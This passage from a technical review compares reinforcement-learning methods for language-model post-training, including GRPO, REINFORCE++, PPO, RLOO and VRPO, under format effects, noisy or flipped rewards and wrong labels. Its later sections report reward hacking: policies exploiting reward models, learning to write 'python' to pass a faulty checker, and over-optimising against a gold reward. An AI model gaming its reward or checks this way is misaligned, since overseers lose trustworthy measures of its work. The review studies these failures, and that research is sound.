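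Much of the improvement in these runs came from presenting answers in the expected format, which a model can learn almost as well from one problem as from a thousand. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports a larger gap between training on one problem and training on the full data. With GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 37.8 to 49.6 on the full data but only to 43.5 on one problem, and training often stalled early.

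### Logic puzzles

The second test uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from *Logic-RL* (2025), which introduced this training set-up, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program can generate such puzzles with any number of people and check the answers exactly.

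Hu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a general model that can handle long texts. GRPO did slightly better on puzzles with two or three people, and REINFORCE++ did better on those with four or more. REINFORCE++ led by 16 points on puzzles with eight people, which were not in the training data.

This is the largest gap in the four tests that isn't distorted by a collapse, but it doesn't look like overfitting. An overfit policy does well on its training data and badly on new data, whereas REINFORCE++ ended with the higher reward in training too. If the overall average gives equal weight to each size from two to eight people, the eight-person puzzles account for only 36% of REINFORCE++'s lead (own calculation). Most of the rest must come from puzzles with four to seven people, which were probably in the training data. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for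 LLMs* (2025) describes the *Logic-RL* training set as covering three to seven people. If Hu and colleagues used the same range, the two-person puzzles, on which GRPO did slightly better, were also new to both policies.

The reward scheme suggests another explanation. In *Logic-RL*, a correctly formatted answer earns 1 point, plus 2 points if the solution is fully correct, −1.5 if it is partly correct or −2 if it is entirely wrong. If half the answers to a puzzle are partly correct and half are entirely wrong, their rewards differ by 0.5 points, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages when half are fully correct and half are partly correct, although those rewards differ by 3.5 points. If Hu and colleagues used these rewards, GRPO put far more weight than REINFORCE++ on distinguishing partly correct answers from entirely wrong ones (own derivation). Groups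 without a fully correct answer are most common on large puzzles, so the harm should be greatest there.

RLOO and the group-baseline variant of REINFORCE++ would also avoid this problem, because neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Hu and colleagues changed only the formula for the advantages. GRPO needs several answers per prompt, so both methods presumably sampled the same number. If so, the test provides no evidence about the effect of covering more prompts in a batch.

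### From MATH to other competitions

For the third test, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the shorter problems from the harder levels of MATH, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Both methods used batches of 32 problems with eight answers each. The batches were therefore equally varied, and only the normalisation could make a difference.

The differences are small. The paper labels the AIME and AMC results as scores for eight attempts per problem, but they match exact shares of correct answers over 16 attempts. On AIME 2024, GRPO got 91 of 480 answers right and REINFORCE++ got 101. On AMC 2023, an easier competition with 40 problems, they got 379 and 387 of 640. GRPO's lead on MATH-500 is five problems. On AIME 2024, randomness in sampling answers from the same two policies could alone give the difference a standard error of up to 2.6 points, more than the 2.1-point gap (own calculation).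 Differences between training runs would add to that error.

Hu and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that GRPO overfits to its training distribution. GRPO does lead on problems like those in training and trail on the two competitions, AIME and AMC, but the gaps are too small to support that interpretation. AIME and AMC also consist of mathematics problems, so the shift from training is fairly mild.

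### Mathematics and code after RLHF

The fourth test uses mathematics and programming problems to evaluate the policies trained on 20,000 general prompts with a learned reward model. Hu and colleagues had also compared these policies on Arena-Hard. Of the four tests, only the fourth compares methods that clearly differ in the number of answers per prompt.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
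|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, batch-wide | 96.21 | 75.20 | 85.98 | 84.39 | 85.45 |
| GRPO | 96.21 | 73.80 | 80.49 | 83.33 | 83.46 |
| ReMax | 96.59 | 75.40 | 78.66 | 82.54 | 83.30 |
| REINFORCE++, group baseline | 95.98 | 72.40 | 78.66 | 85.45 | 83.12 |
| RLOO | 96.44 | 72.40 | 79.27 | 82.54 | 82.67 |

The paper reports an average of 84.05 for ReMax, but ReMax's four scores average 83.30. Nearly 70% of REINFORCE++'s lead over GRPO comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where REINFORCE++ solved nine more than GRPO. Without HumanEval, the lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.8 (own calculation).

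ReMax helps to separate the two parts of the proposed mechanism because it trains on one answer per prompt, like the basic version of REINFORCE++, but has a separate baseline for each prompt. If prompt-specific baselines caused overfitting, ReMax should do clearly worse than REINFORCE++. It is clearly worse only on HumanEval, and its average on the other three tests is within half a point of that of REINFORCE++ (own calculation). GRPO also uses a different KL penalty from the basic version of REINFORCE++ and moved further from the starting model in these runs, which could affect skills that the reward model doesn't measure.

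The scores seem too high for the starting model that Hu and colleagues name, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Meta's instruction-tuned model of that size scored about 80% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH at its release, far below the 96% and 72% to 75% in the table. Perhaps the paper names the wrong model, or the scoring was unusual. The methods can still be compared if they all started from the same model, but it is uncertain which model the result applies to. The policies may also have already seen mathematics and code in training, because the 20,000 prompts came from a broad mixture of sources.

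### How much weight easy prompts should get

The claim that GRPO overfits to easy prompts also depends on how much those prompts contribute to training. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that GRPO and RLOO give the most weight to prompts with intermediate success rates. Under GRPO with pass/fail rewards, a prompt solved 95% of the time pushes the policy towards its correct answers 44% as strongly as a prompt solved half the time. Under RLOO, it does so 19% as strongly (both figures are own calculations). GRPO thus gives easy prompts more weight than RLOO does, but still less than it gives prompts of medium difficulty.

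If this extra weight caused harmful overfitting, GRPO should score worse than RLOO on new problems. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with each method on arithmetic puzzles, such as combining six given numbers to make 952, and both methods levelled off at about 74%. They also found no notable difference when they trained two models that were already fairly good at mathematics after supervised fine-tuning. The test problems were the same kind as the training problems, so these results don't show how the methods compare when the task changes.

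Giving hard prompts more weight helped when the policy could barely solve the task at the start. On the arithmetic puzzles, the new weightings reached about 80%. A model trained from scratch on school mathematics improved slightly more than with GRPO, while the two fine-tuned models gained nothing.

Part of the benefit came from prompts on which every answer was wrong. GRPO ignores these prompts, but Heckel and colleagues' weightings give each wrong answer a negative advantage, as the basic version of REINFORCE++ does. When they made one of their weightings ignore these prompts too, training on the arithmetic puzzles became less stable and ended at a lower score. A batch-wide baseline might therefore help on hard prompts, apart from avoiding overfitting on easy ones. But when most answers are wrong, they can dominate the update. On school mathematics, the base model solved only 1.3% of problems,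 and Heckel and colleagues had to ignore the all-wrong prompts for the first 50 to 100 steps.

### More prompts or more answers

The other part of the proposed mechanism is that, when the total number of answers is fixed, sampling more answers per prompt means training on fewer prompts. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, tested this trade-off directly by training Qwen3-1.7B on a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems and varying how the same number of answers was divided among prompts. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration and ran each one twice.

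In the table, every step uses 128 answers. The scores are percentages on 500 unseen problems after 250 steps, and the untrained model scored 37.5.

| Prompts × answers per step | Prompts drawn in total | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 8,000 | 40.9 | 42.9 |
| 16 × 8 | 4,000 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| 8 × 16 | 2,000 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| 4 × 32 | 1,000 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

When prompts were chosen at random, using eight times as many per batch did not improve the result. The configuration with the fewest prompts scored highest, but its lead of 0.7 points is within the variation between runs (own calculation). This is evidence against the idea that using fewer prompts per batch makes GRPO generalise worse. The evidence is limited because the policy rarely saw the same problem twice, all configurations used at least four answers per prompt, and the test problems came from the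 same collection as the training problems.

More answers per prompt help GRPO by reducing the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. With random prompts, that share was 62% for groups of four and 31% for groups of 32. Large groups were less necessary when a selection method supplied prompts likely to produce both correct and wrong answers, and 32 prompts with four answers each then gave the best score. Any benefit from prompt variety therefore seems to depend on whether the prompts produce this mix of answers.

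The best group size also depends on the amount of compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, for a fixed number of different prompts, 7-billion-parameter models learned most with 32 answers per prompt, the largest group size tested. At equal compute, smaller groups did better on low budgets and larger groups on high ones.

Koyluoglu's learning-rate results also cast doubt on small gaps between methods. With four prompts and four answers per step, doubling the learning rate lowered the score from 41.0 to 36.9. Selected prompts beat random ones by an average of 0.3 points at one shared learning rate and 1.3 points at another. Hu and colleagues used the same settings for GRPO and REINFORCE++ in their puzzle and MATH tests. But the two methods scale their advantages differently, so a learning rate that suits one may not suit the other, which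 alone could produce differences of a point or two.

### Filtering and selecting prompts

There is good evidence that GRPO, at least, benefits from carefully chosen prompts, as Hu and colleagues claim. In Koyluoglu's study, the untrained model failed all eight attempts on 34% of the problems and succeeded on all eight for 17%, so GRPO could initially learn little or nothing from about half the problems. Koyluoglu compared several remedies, using batches of eight prompts and eight answers.

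| Choice of prompts | Accuracy | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.2 | 64 |
| Remove always-failed and always-solved problems before training | 41.2 | 64 |
| Fixed weights that favour hard but solvable problems | 41.6 | 64 |
| Update the choice during training | 42.3 | 64 |
| Generate more answers and drop groups with equal rewards (DAPO) | 42.5 | 137 |

Simple filtering added about 1 point, and choosing prompts throughout training added 2. These gains may usually be smaller, since this batch configuration was one of the two in which selection helped most.

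GRPO still improved with random prompts, by 2.7 points over the untrained model. It wasted many of the answers it generated, an inefficiency that can occur without overfitting. But this waste can't be the whole explanation, because across ten batch configurations, the share of uninformative groups that selection removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The gain was larger when a batch contained a wider range of difficulty levels, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu widened the range within a fixed configuration, accuracy rose much less than this correlation predicted, so the wider range may not be the cause.

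Hu and colleagues claim that REINFORCE++ doesn't need such selection. Testing that claim would require repeating this comparison with REINFORCE++, which they did not report doing. With one answer per prompt, REINFORCE++ has no groups to discard, but prompts that are always solved or always failed still take up space in the batch and add noise.

Prompt selection matters for PPO too. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues used PPO on models with about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. They started with one million prompts covering mathematics, code, creative writing and other tasks. Adding five million more did not improve the smaller model, and its test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then fell.

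The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer, where a score of 0.5 meant equal quality. The answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many exploited the reward model and were worse than the references. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

Shen and colleagues kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between types of task. They also trained on code and mathematics first, because the rewards for those tasks are harder to exploit. Together, these changes raised overall test scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points, and human judges rated the larger model 3.2 points higher. Prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1 of the larger model's 1.4-point gain on the harder test set. Keeping 20% or 50% of the prompts gave worse results than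 keeping 10%.

Prompts that easily earn the policy a high reward can therefore harm training even with a critic and no group baseline. This supports Hu and colleagues' concern about easy prompts but not their explanation, because the harm came from the reward model's errors on those prompts. It also suggests that PPO needs careful prompt selection even though it has a critic. The two papers share an author, Wei Shen. Shen and colleagues did not train a critic-free method on the same prompts, so their results don't show whether GRPO or REINFORCE++ would have gained more or less than PPO from the selection.

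## Tests with noisy rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues tested robustness to noise directly, by corrupting the rewards on purpose. They added a random number to every reward-model score, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1, 3 or 5:

$$r_\sigma(x,y) = r(x,y) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Training with noisy rewards lowered the original, uncorrupted reward under both RLOO and RAFT, which imitates only the highest-scoring answer in each group. The drop was far larger for RAFT at the two higher noise levels.

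These noise levels are high. In the same study, the trained Llama policies' dialogue answers had a reward variance of about 3, or a standard deviation of about 1.7. With that spread, the better of two answers would score higher 83% of the time at $\sigma=1$, but only 61% at $\sigma=5$ (own calculation). When noise reverses the ranking, RAFT imitates the worse answer and discards the better one. RLOO trains on both, so the noise leaves its average update unchanged.

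Ahmadian and colleagues did not run PPO in this test, so the result does not show that RLOO tolerates noise better than PPO. The noise was also purely random, whereas a real reward model makes systematic errors.

### A critic designed to absorb noise

*VRPO* argues the opposite, that a good critic protects training from a bad reward. It keeps PPO's policy update but changes how the critic learns.

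An ordinary critic can use any detail of the text to fit its training rewards, including details that happened to coincide with a wrong reward. VRPO restricts this with an information bottleneck. The critic turns the text into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, draws a random vector $z$ from the normal distribution they define, and predicts the reward from $z$ alone. Its training loss is

$$\big(V(z)-\hat R\big)^2 + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,s^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big) + L_{\text{language}},$$

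where $\hat R$ is the critic's training target and $\eta$ sets the strength of the bottleneck. The middle term charges the critic for every bit of information about the text that $z$ carries. A feature that predicts the reward across many answers is worth the charge, while a chance pattern usually isn't.

The last term ties the critic to the meaning of the text. VRPO attaches a frozen language-model output layer to the critic, so that the critic also predicts the next token. Two losses then penalise high entropy (uncertain predictions) and high perplexity (a low probability for the token that actually follows). Both losses apply only where the uncertainty is high, with thresholds set to include about 80% of tokens.

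### Training on majority votes

The first set of experiments replaced correct answers with majority votes. The original model answered each mathematics question five times, and the most common answer became the label if at least three agreed. For Qwen3-8B, this left 31,209 of 39,000 questions. The policy was then rewarded for matching the label. The label errors are systematic because, when the model's most common answer is wrong, the policy is rewarded every time it gives that answer.

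The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Critic | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 22.37 | 30.78 | 34.64 |
| GRPO | No | 14.41 | 32.43 | 35.19 |
| REINFORCE++ | No | 18.59 | 33.26 | 36.60 |
| Dr. GRPO | No | 23.65 | 32.19 | 36.59 |
| PPO | Yes | 20.60 | 32.51 | 34.55 |
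| VRPO | Yes | 25.08 | 34.56 | 38.14 |

VRPO scored highest on all three models, but ordinary PPO did not consistently beat the critic-free methods. On Qwen2.5, the weakest model, PPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and REINFORCE++, but Dr. GRPO improved on the starting model. On Qwen3-8B, PPO came last and was the only method that scored below the starting model. On Llama 3.1 8B, where only 42% of the labels were correct, PPO scored 1.1 points lower than GRPO on the mathematics tests.

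Dr. GRPO has no critic either, but it scored 9 points higher than GRPO on Qwen2.5, so the missing critic cannot explain GRPO's collapse there. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and by the length of the answer, and Dr. GRPO omits both steps. Unless the gap is due to chance, one of these divisions is a more likely cause.

VRPO's lead is less reliable than it looks from the averages. On Qwen2.5 it beat Dr. GRPO by 1.4 points, but all of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where the difference amounts to three problems out of 30. The two methods have the same average on the other six tests (own calculation).

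Another experiment trained a Qwen2.5 policy on majority votes for the test questions themselves and tested each part of VRPO separately. On the four mathematics tests, PPO averaged 39.5%, the bottleneck alone 38.5%, the language losses alone 39.3% and full VRPO 42.4% (partly own calculation). Neither part alone beat PPO. The 80% token setting was also the best of nine on these same tests, which favours VRPO in the comparison.

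None of these comparisons includes a run on correct labels. Such a run would show how much accuracy each method loses to wrong labels, and whether VRPO resists noise or trains better in general. The tables also give a single score for each method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to know which of the smaller gaps would appear again if training were repeated.

### A flawed reward model for dialogue

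The second set of experiments is closer to ordinary RLHF. The policy held multi-turn conversations about tasks such as insurance, deliveries and renting a home, and a reward model trained on 36,000 labelled examples scored its replies. GPT-4o then tested the policies in conversation. Their score is the average of how often they completed the task, how well they handled the details and how well they conversed.

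| Training step | PPO | GRPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 88.17 | 83.63 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 81.40 | 48.10 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 52.40 | 39.10 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 48.07 | 36.27 | 83.77 |
| End | 40.13 | 36.17 | 83.80 |

At the end of training, VRPO led PPO by almost 44 points. But PPO had scored 88.17 at step 50, level with VRPO's best, so early stopping would have removed most of the gap. A developer who uses PPO here and watches only the training reward could therefore end up with a much worse model, but testing checkpoints against a gold reward would avoid almost all of that loss.

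PPO's score also held up longer than GRPO's, which was already below its starting value at step 50 and 33 points behind PPO's at step 100. This favours an ordinary critic, although the evidence comes from one task and one reward model. The dialogue comparison did not include Dr. GRPO or RLOO, so GRPO's normalisation could again explain the gap.

The reward model's error in this test was systematic. PPO's and GRPO's answers grew much longer during training, while VRPO's hardly changed in length. *VRPO* attributes the collapse to a reward model that favours long answers. At $\lambda=1$, even a perfect critic leaves the push towards longer answers in place, so VRPO's critic could weaken it only with a lower $\lambda$ or by slowing the policy's learning (own derivation). If a lower $\lambda$ is the explanation, VRPO benefits from the bias that Ahmadian and colleagues regard as PPO's weakness.

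VRPO may also have delayed the problem without solving it, since its score fell 4.3 points from its peak. Applying the same changes to the reward model instead of the critic did not prevent the collapse, and PPO ended at 47.67.

### Verdicts flipped at a known rate

Flipping verifiable rewards at random gives a cleaner test, because experimenters know the error rate and can compare each run with one that uses correct rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this with PPO in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with $\lambda=1$, no KL penalty and 20 steps of critic training before the first policy update. For a random share of questions, they rewarded every wrong answer and gave every correct one zero.

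With correct rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, the peak was 72.02%. At 50%, where the reward contains no information, training collapsed. The main results cover 150 steps of 128 samples, so few questions can have come up more than once, and the flips acted as new random errors rather than repeated errors on the same questions (own calculation).

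This kind of noise is harder on PPO than on group methods. Suppose the policy always solves a question. With 40% flips, the critic learns to predict a reward of 0.6, so every answer gets an advantage of +0.4 if the reward is correct and −0.6 if it is flipped. In RLOO and GRPO, the answers' rewards are equal whether or not they are flipped, so their advantages are zero (own derivation). PPO's result is therefore good evidence that a critic used only as a baseline can tolerate a lot of random noise, at least on this model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on wrong verdicts, reports that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30% flips in the same study as this PPO result.

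Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips on individual answers to do little lasting harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that individual flips did more harm than group flips on programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping only 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

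A group baseline can explain this, because individual flips create false signals on questions that would otherwise have none. If all eight answers to a question are correct, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. With individual flips at 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight answers gets the wrong reward. If exactly one does, GRPO gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65 (own calculation).

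Random reward errors scale the learning signal by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate of false acceptances and $\rho^-$ is the rate of false rejections. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO the policy learns if $J$ is positive, does not change on average if it is zero, and learns the wrong thing if it is negative. In programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the score with correct rewards was 20.8. At $J=0.3$ it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

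The formula may explain why false acceptances do more harm than false rejections on hard tasks. For a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the gap in advantage is 0.89 with 10% false acceptances and 60% false rejections. Swapping the two rates leaves $J$ unchanged but raises $p'$ from 0.13 to 0.63, which shrinks the gap to 0.62 (own calculation). Under Dr. GRPO or RLOO, the gap would be the same in both cases.

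Random errors can also do lasting damage. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, independent reward flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. The penalty has more influence when flips weaken the reward, so longer training may not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy in the noisy runs by about 6 points.

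The study estimates the two error rates and corrects the advantages for them. With real reward models, this raised scores by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. It also assumes that a checker has one error rate for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones, which is seldom true of a learned reward model.

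Gupta and Joshi list training results from 16 studies of wrong reward verdicts and mark only the study by Lv and colleagues as using PPO. Comparing its performance losses with those in the GRPO studies provides little evidence about the critic's effect, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and the kinds of verdicts flipped.

### Reward models of different accuracy

Lv and colleagues also trained PPO policies on learned reward models, which is more relevant to RLHF. They saved one reward model at three stages of its training, when its validation accuracy was 85%, 75% and 65%. They used each version to train Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions from HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 200 other questions.

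The policy trained with the 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%. PPO therefore did only slightly worse when accuracy fell to 75%, but much worse when it fell to 65%. However, the less accurate models also gave more similar scores to all answers, with variances of 0.194 for the 85% model, 0.116 for the 75% model and 0.067 for the 65% model. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts slower learning when scores vary less, and all three policies trained for only 200 steps. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of accuracy and variance. They did not test a critic-free method with these reward models.

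### Rewards that ignore the answer

The flip tests may overstate how well any algorithm handles noise, because some models improve with almost no information from the reward. Lv and colleagues rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first I need to", without checking answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.21%, less than 2 points below the run with 40% flips, then declined as the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space.

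Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards that had little to do with correctness.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Answer matches the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Answer matches a label chosen for being wrong | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 half the time | 21.4 |
| Answer appears in the required box | 13.8 |

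Training Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But random rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, rewards that did not use correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

When rewards are random, GRPO's advantages average to zero for every answer, so without clipping the policy would only drift at random. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping gives the drift a direction. Once a token's probability has changed by more than 20% within a batch, only updates that move it back towards its starting value still count. A token that starts with a probability above 83% cannot rise by 20%, so clipping can affect it only after a fall, and then only by favouring updates that raise it again (own derivation). Random rewards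 therefore reinforce what the policy was already very likely to write.

Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

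If this explanation is right, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ could look more robust to noise than RLOO and ReMax on Qwen models simply because their clipping amplifies behaviors the model already had, regardless of which baseline they use.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still credits clipping, but other researchers dispute this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping's effect is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that leaked into the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable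 gains.

A small drop in MATH-500 score with a Qwen model is weak evidence of robustness. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Labels that are wrong every time

Wrong answer keys produce systematic error, since the same wrong answer earns a reward whenever the policy gives it. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. They found that eight in a sample of 20 were correct, some because the problem had several valid answers and others because the checker missed an equivalent form. After checking the whole set, they removed 16.4% of it and kept 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

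When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO, the policy trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on the AIME competition and 8.5 points lower on the AMC competition than the policy trained on correct labels. The policy trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Replacing a tenth of the labels lowered scores by 1.5 points on average.

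The wrong labels were answers the model itself had produced, so they were easy to learn. The policy earned more than twice as much reward on them as on correct labels, while its answers became shorter. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model. Lv and colleagues' random flips reinforced no particular wrong answer, because every wrong answer to a flipped question received the same reward.

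Zhu and Kang also tested five modifications of GRPO with half the labels wrong, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and a correction for known error rates that assumes errors do not depend on the question. All five performed about as well as GRPO did on the same labels, and more than 3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. Dr. GRPO's large lead over GRPO in the VRPO experiments is therefore not a general advantage under wrong labels. Zhu and Kang did not test PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++.

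Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the original versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones, across five models.

Some systematic errors do little harm, though. The tests that come with MBPP, a set of short programming problems, sometimes accept incorrect programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently did not learn to exploit the faulty tests.

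*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared random and systematic reward errors on the same simple arithmetic tasks. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. When the word earned a reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. These outcomes depended on how often the policy used the word at the start and how much more reward it earned by doing so, and the overall error rate did not predict them.

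## Tests with rewards that can be exploited

The experimenters planted the word "python" as an exploit, so they could count how often it appeared. With an ordinary reward model, nobody knows in advance which flaws the policy will find. A test for reward hacking therefore has to measure a gold reward throughout training and look for the point where it stops rising with the training reward.

### Gold reward against training reward

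Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the best-known test of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements cost too much to collect at every stage of many runs, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a smaller model's scores. The gold model also scored the policy, but those scores were not used to train it.

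The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and a larger $\beta$ means that over-optimisation starts sooner. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak (own derivation).

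Simple random error can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the training reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of training reward is worth

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of gold reward on average. Noise that varies as much as real quality would halve the value of each point, but more training reward would still mean better answers. The fall must come from noise with a different distribution or from errors that the policy learned to exploit.

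The KL penalty, the standard defence, raised the training reward reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. It worked like early stopping, because it kept the policy from moving as far along the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other runs.

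"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compares PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers, keeps the one with the highest score and trains nothing. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the starting policy, and PPO needed far more KL to reach a similar reward. The paper concludes that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimised, because a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against training reward, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

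All the reinforcement learning in these experiments used PPO, but the pattern does not depend on having a critic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, which have neither a critic nor a separate reward model, with GPT-4 win rates as the gold measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same qualitative trade-off for GRPO on legal reasoning. Part of the decline in that study came from a switch to a different kind of output, termed "strategic abstention" in the paper's title.

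Over-optimisation therefore happens with and without a critic. None of these studies shows which methods are more prone to it, because none trains PPO, RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ on the same reward model and compares their gold rewards at equal training reward. The dialogue test in *VRPO* comes closest. It used GPT-4o as the gold measure and found that PPO collapsed later than GRPO, but it compared the methods at equal numbers of training steps rather than at equal training reward. Ahmadian and colleagues left over-optimisation out of their RLOO study and wrote that the question "deserves a dedicated study".

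### What a KL curve can show

Hu and colleagues take two curves from the general RLHF experiment as a sign that GRPO was hacking the reward model. GRPO's training reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily and stayed much closer to the starting model.

The suspicion is reasonable, since over-optimised policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments had both a high training reward and a high KL. But policies that were still improving also had both, and only the gold reward distinguished the two groups. The closest measure to a gold reward in the REINFORCE++ experiment is the final Arena-Hard score, which was 46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for REINFORCE++.

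The tie doesn't show that GRPO avoided over-optimisation either. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ in Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 20. Policies at a KL of 9 and 38 both have a gold reward of 1.68, although only the second has over-optimised (own calculation). Arena-Hard scores for earlier checkpoints would show whether GRPO had passed its peak.

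The two runs differed in more than normalisation. GRPO sampled four answers per prompt instead of one, and its KL penalty does less to restrain answers that have become much more probable. This weaker penalty alone could explain a higher KL.

Hu and colleagues associate this kind of hacking with longer answers, but the lengths they report don't fit an explanation based on group normalisation. Training with RLOO produced the longest answers, although RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and training with ReMax produced the shortest, although ReMax has a separate baseline for each prompt.

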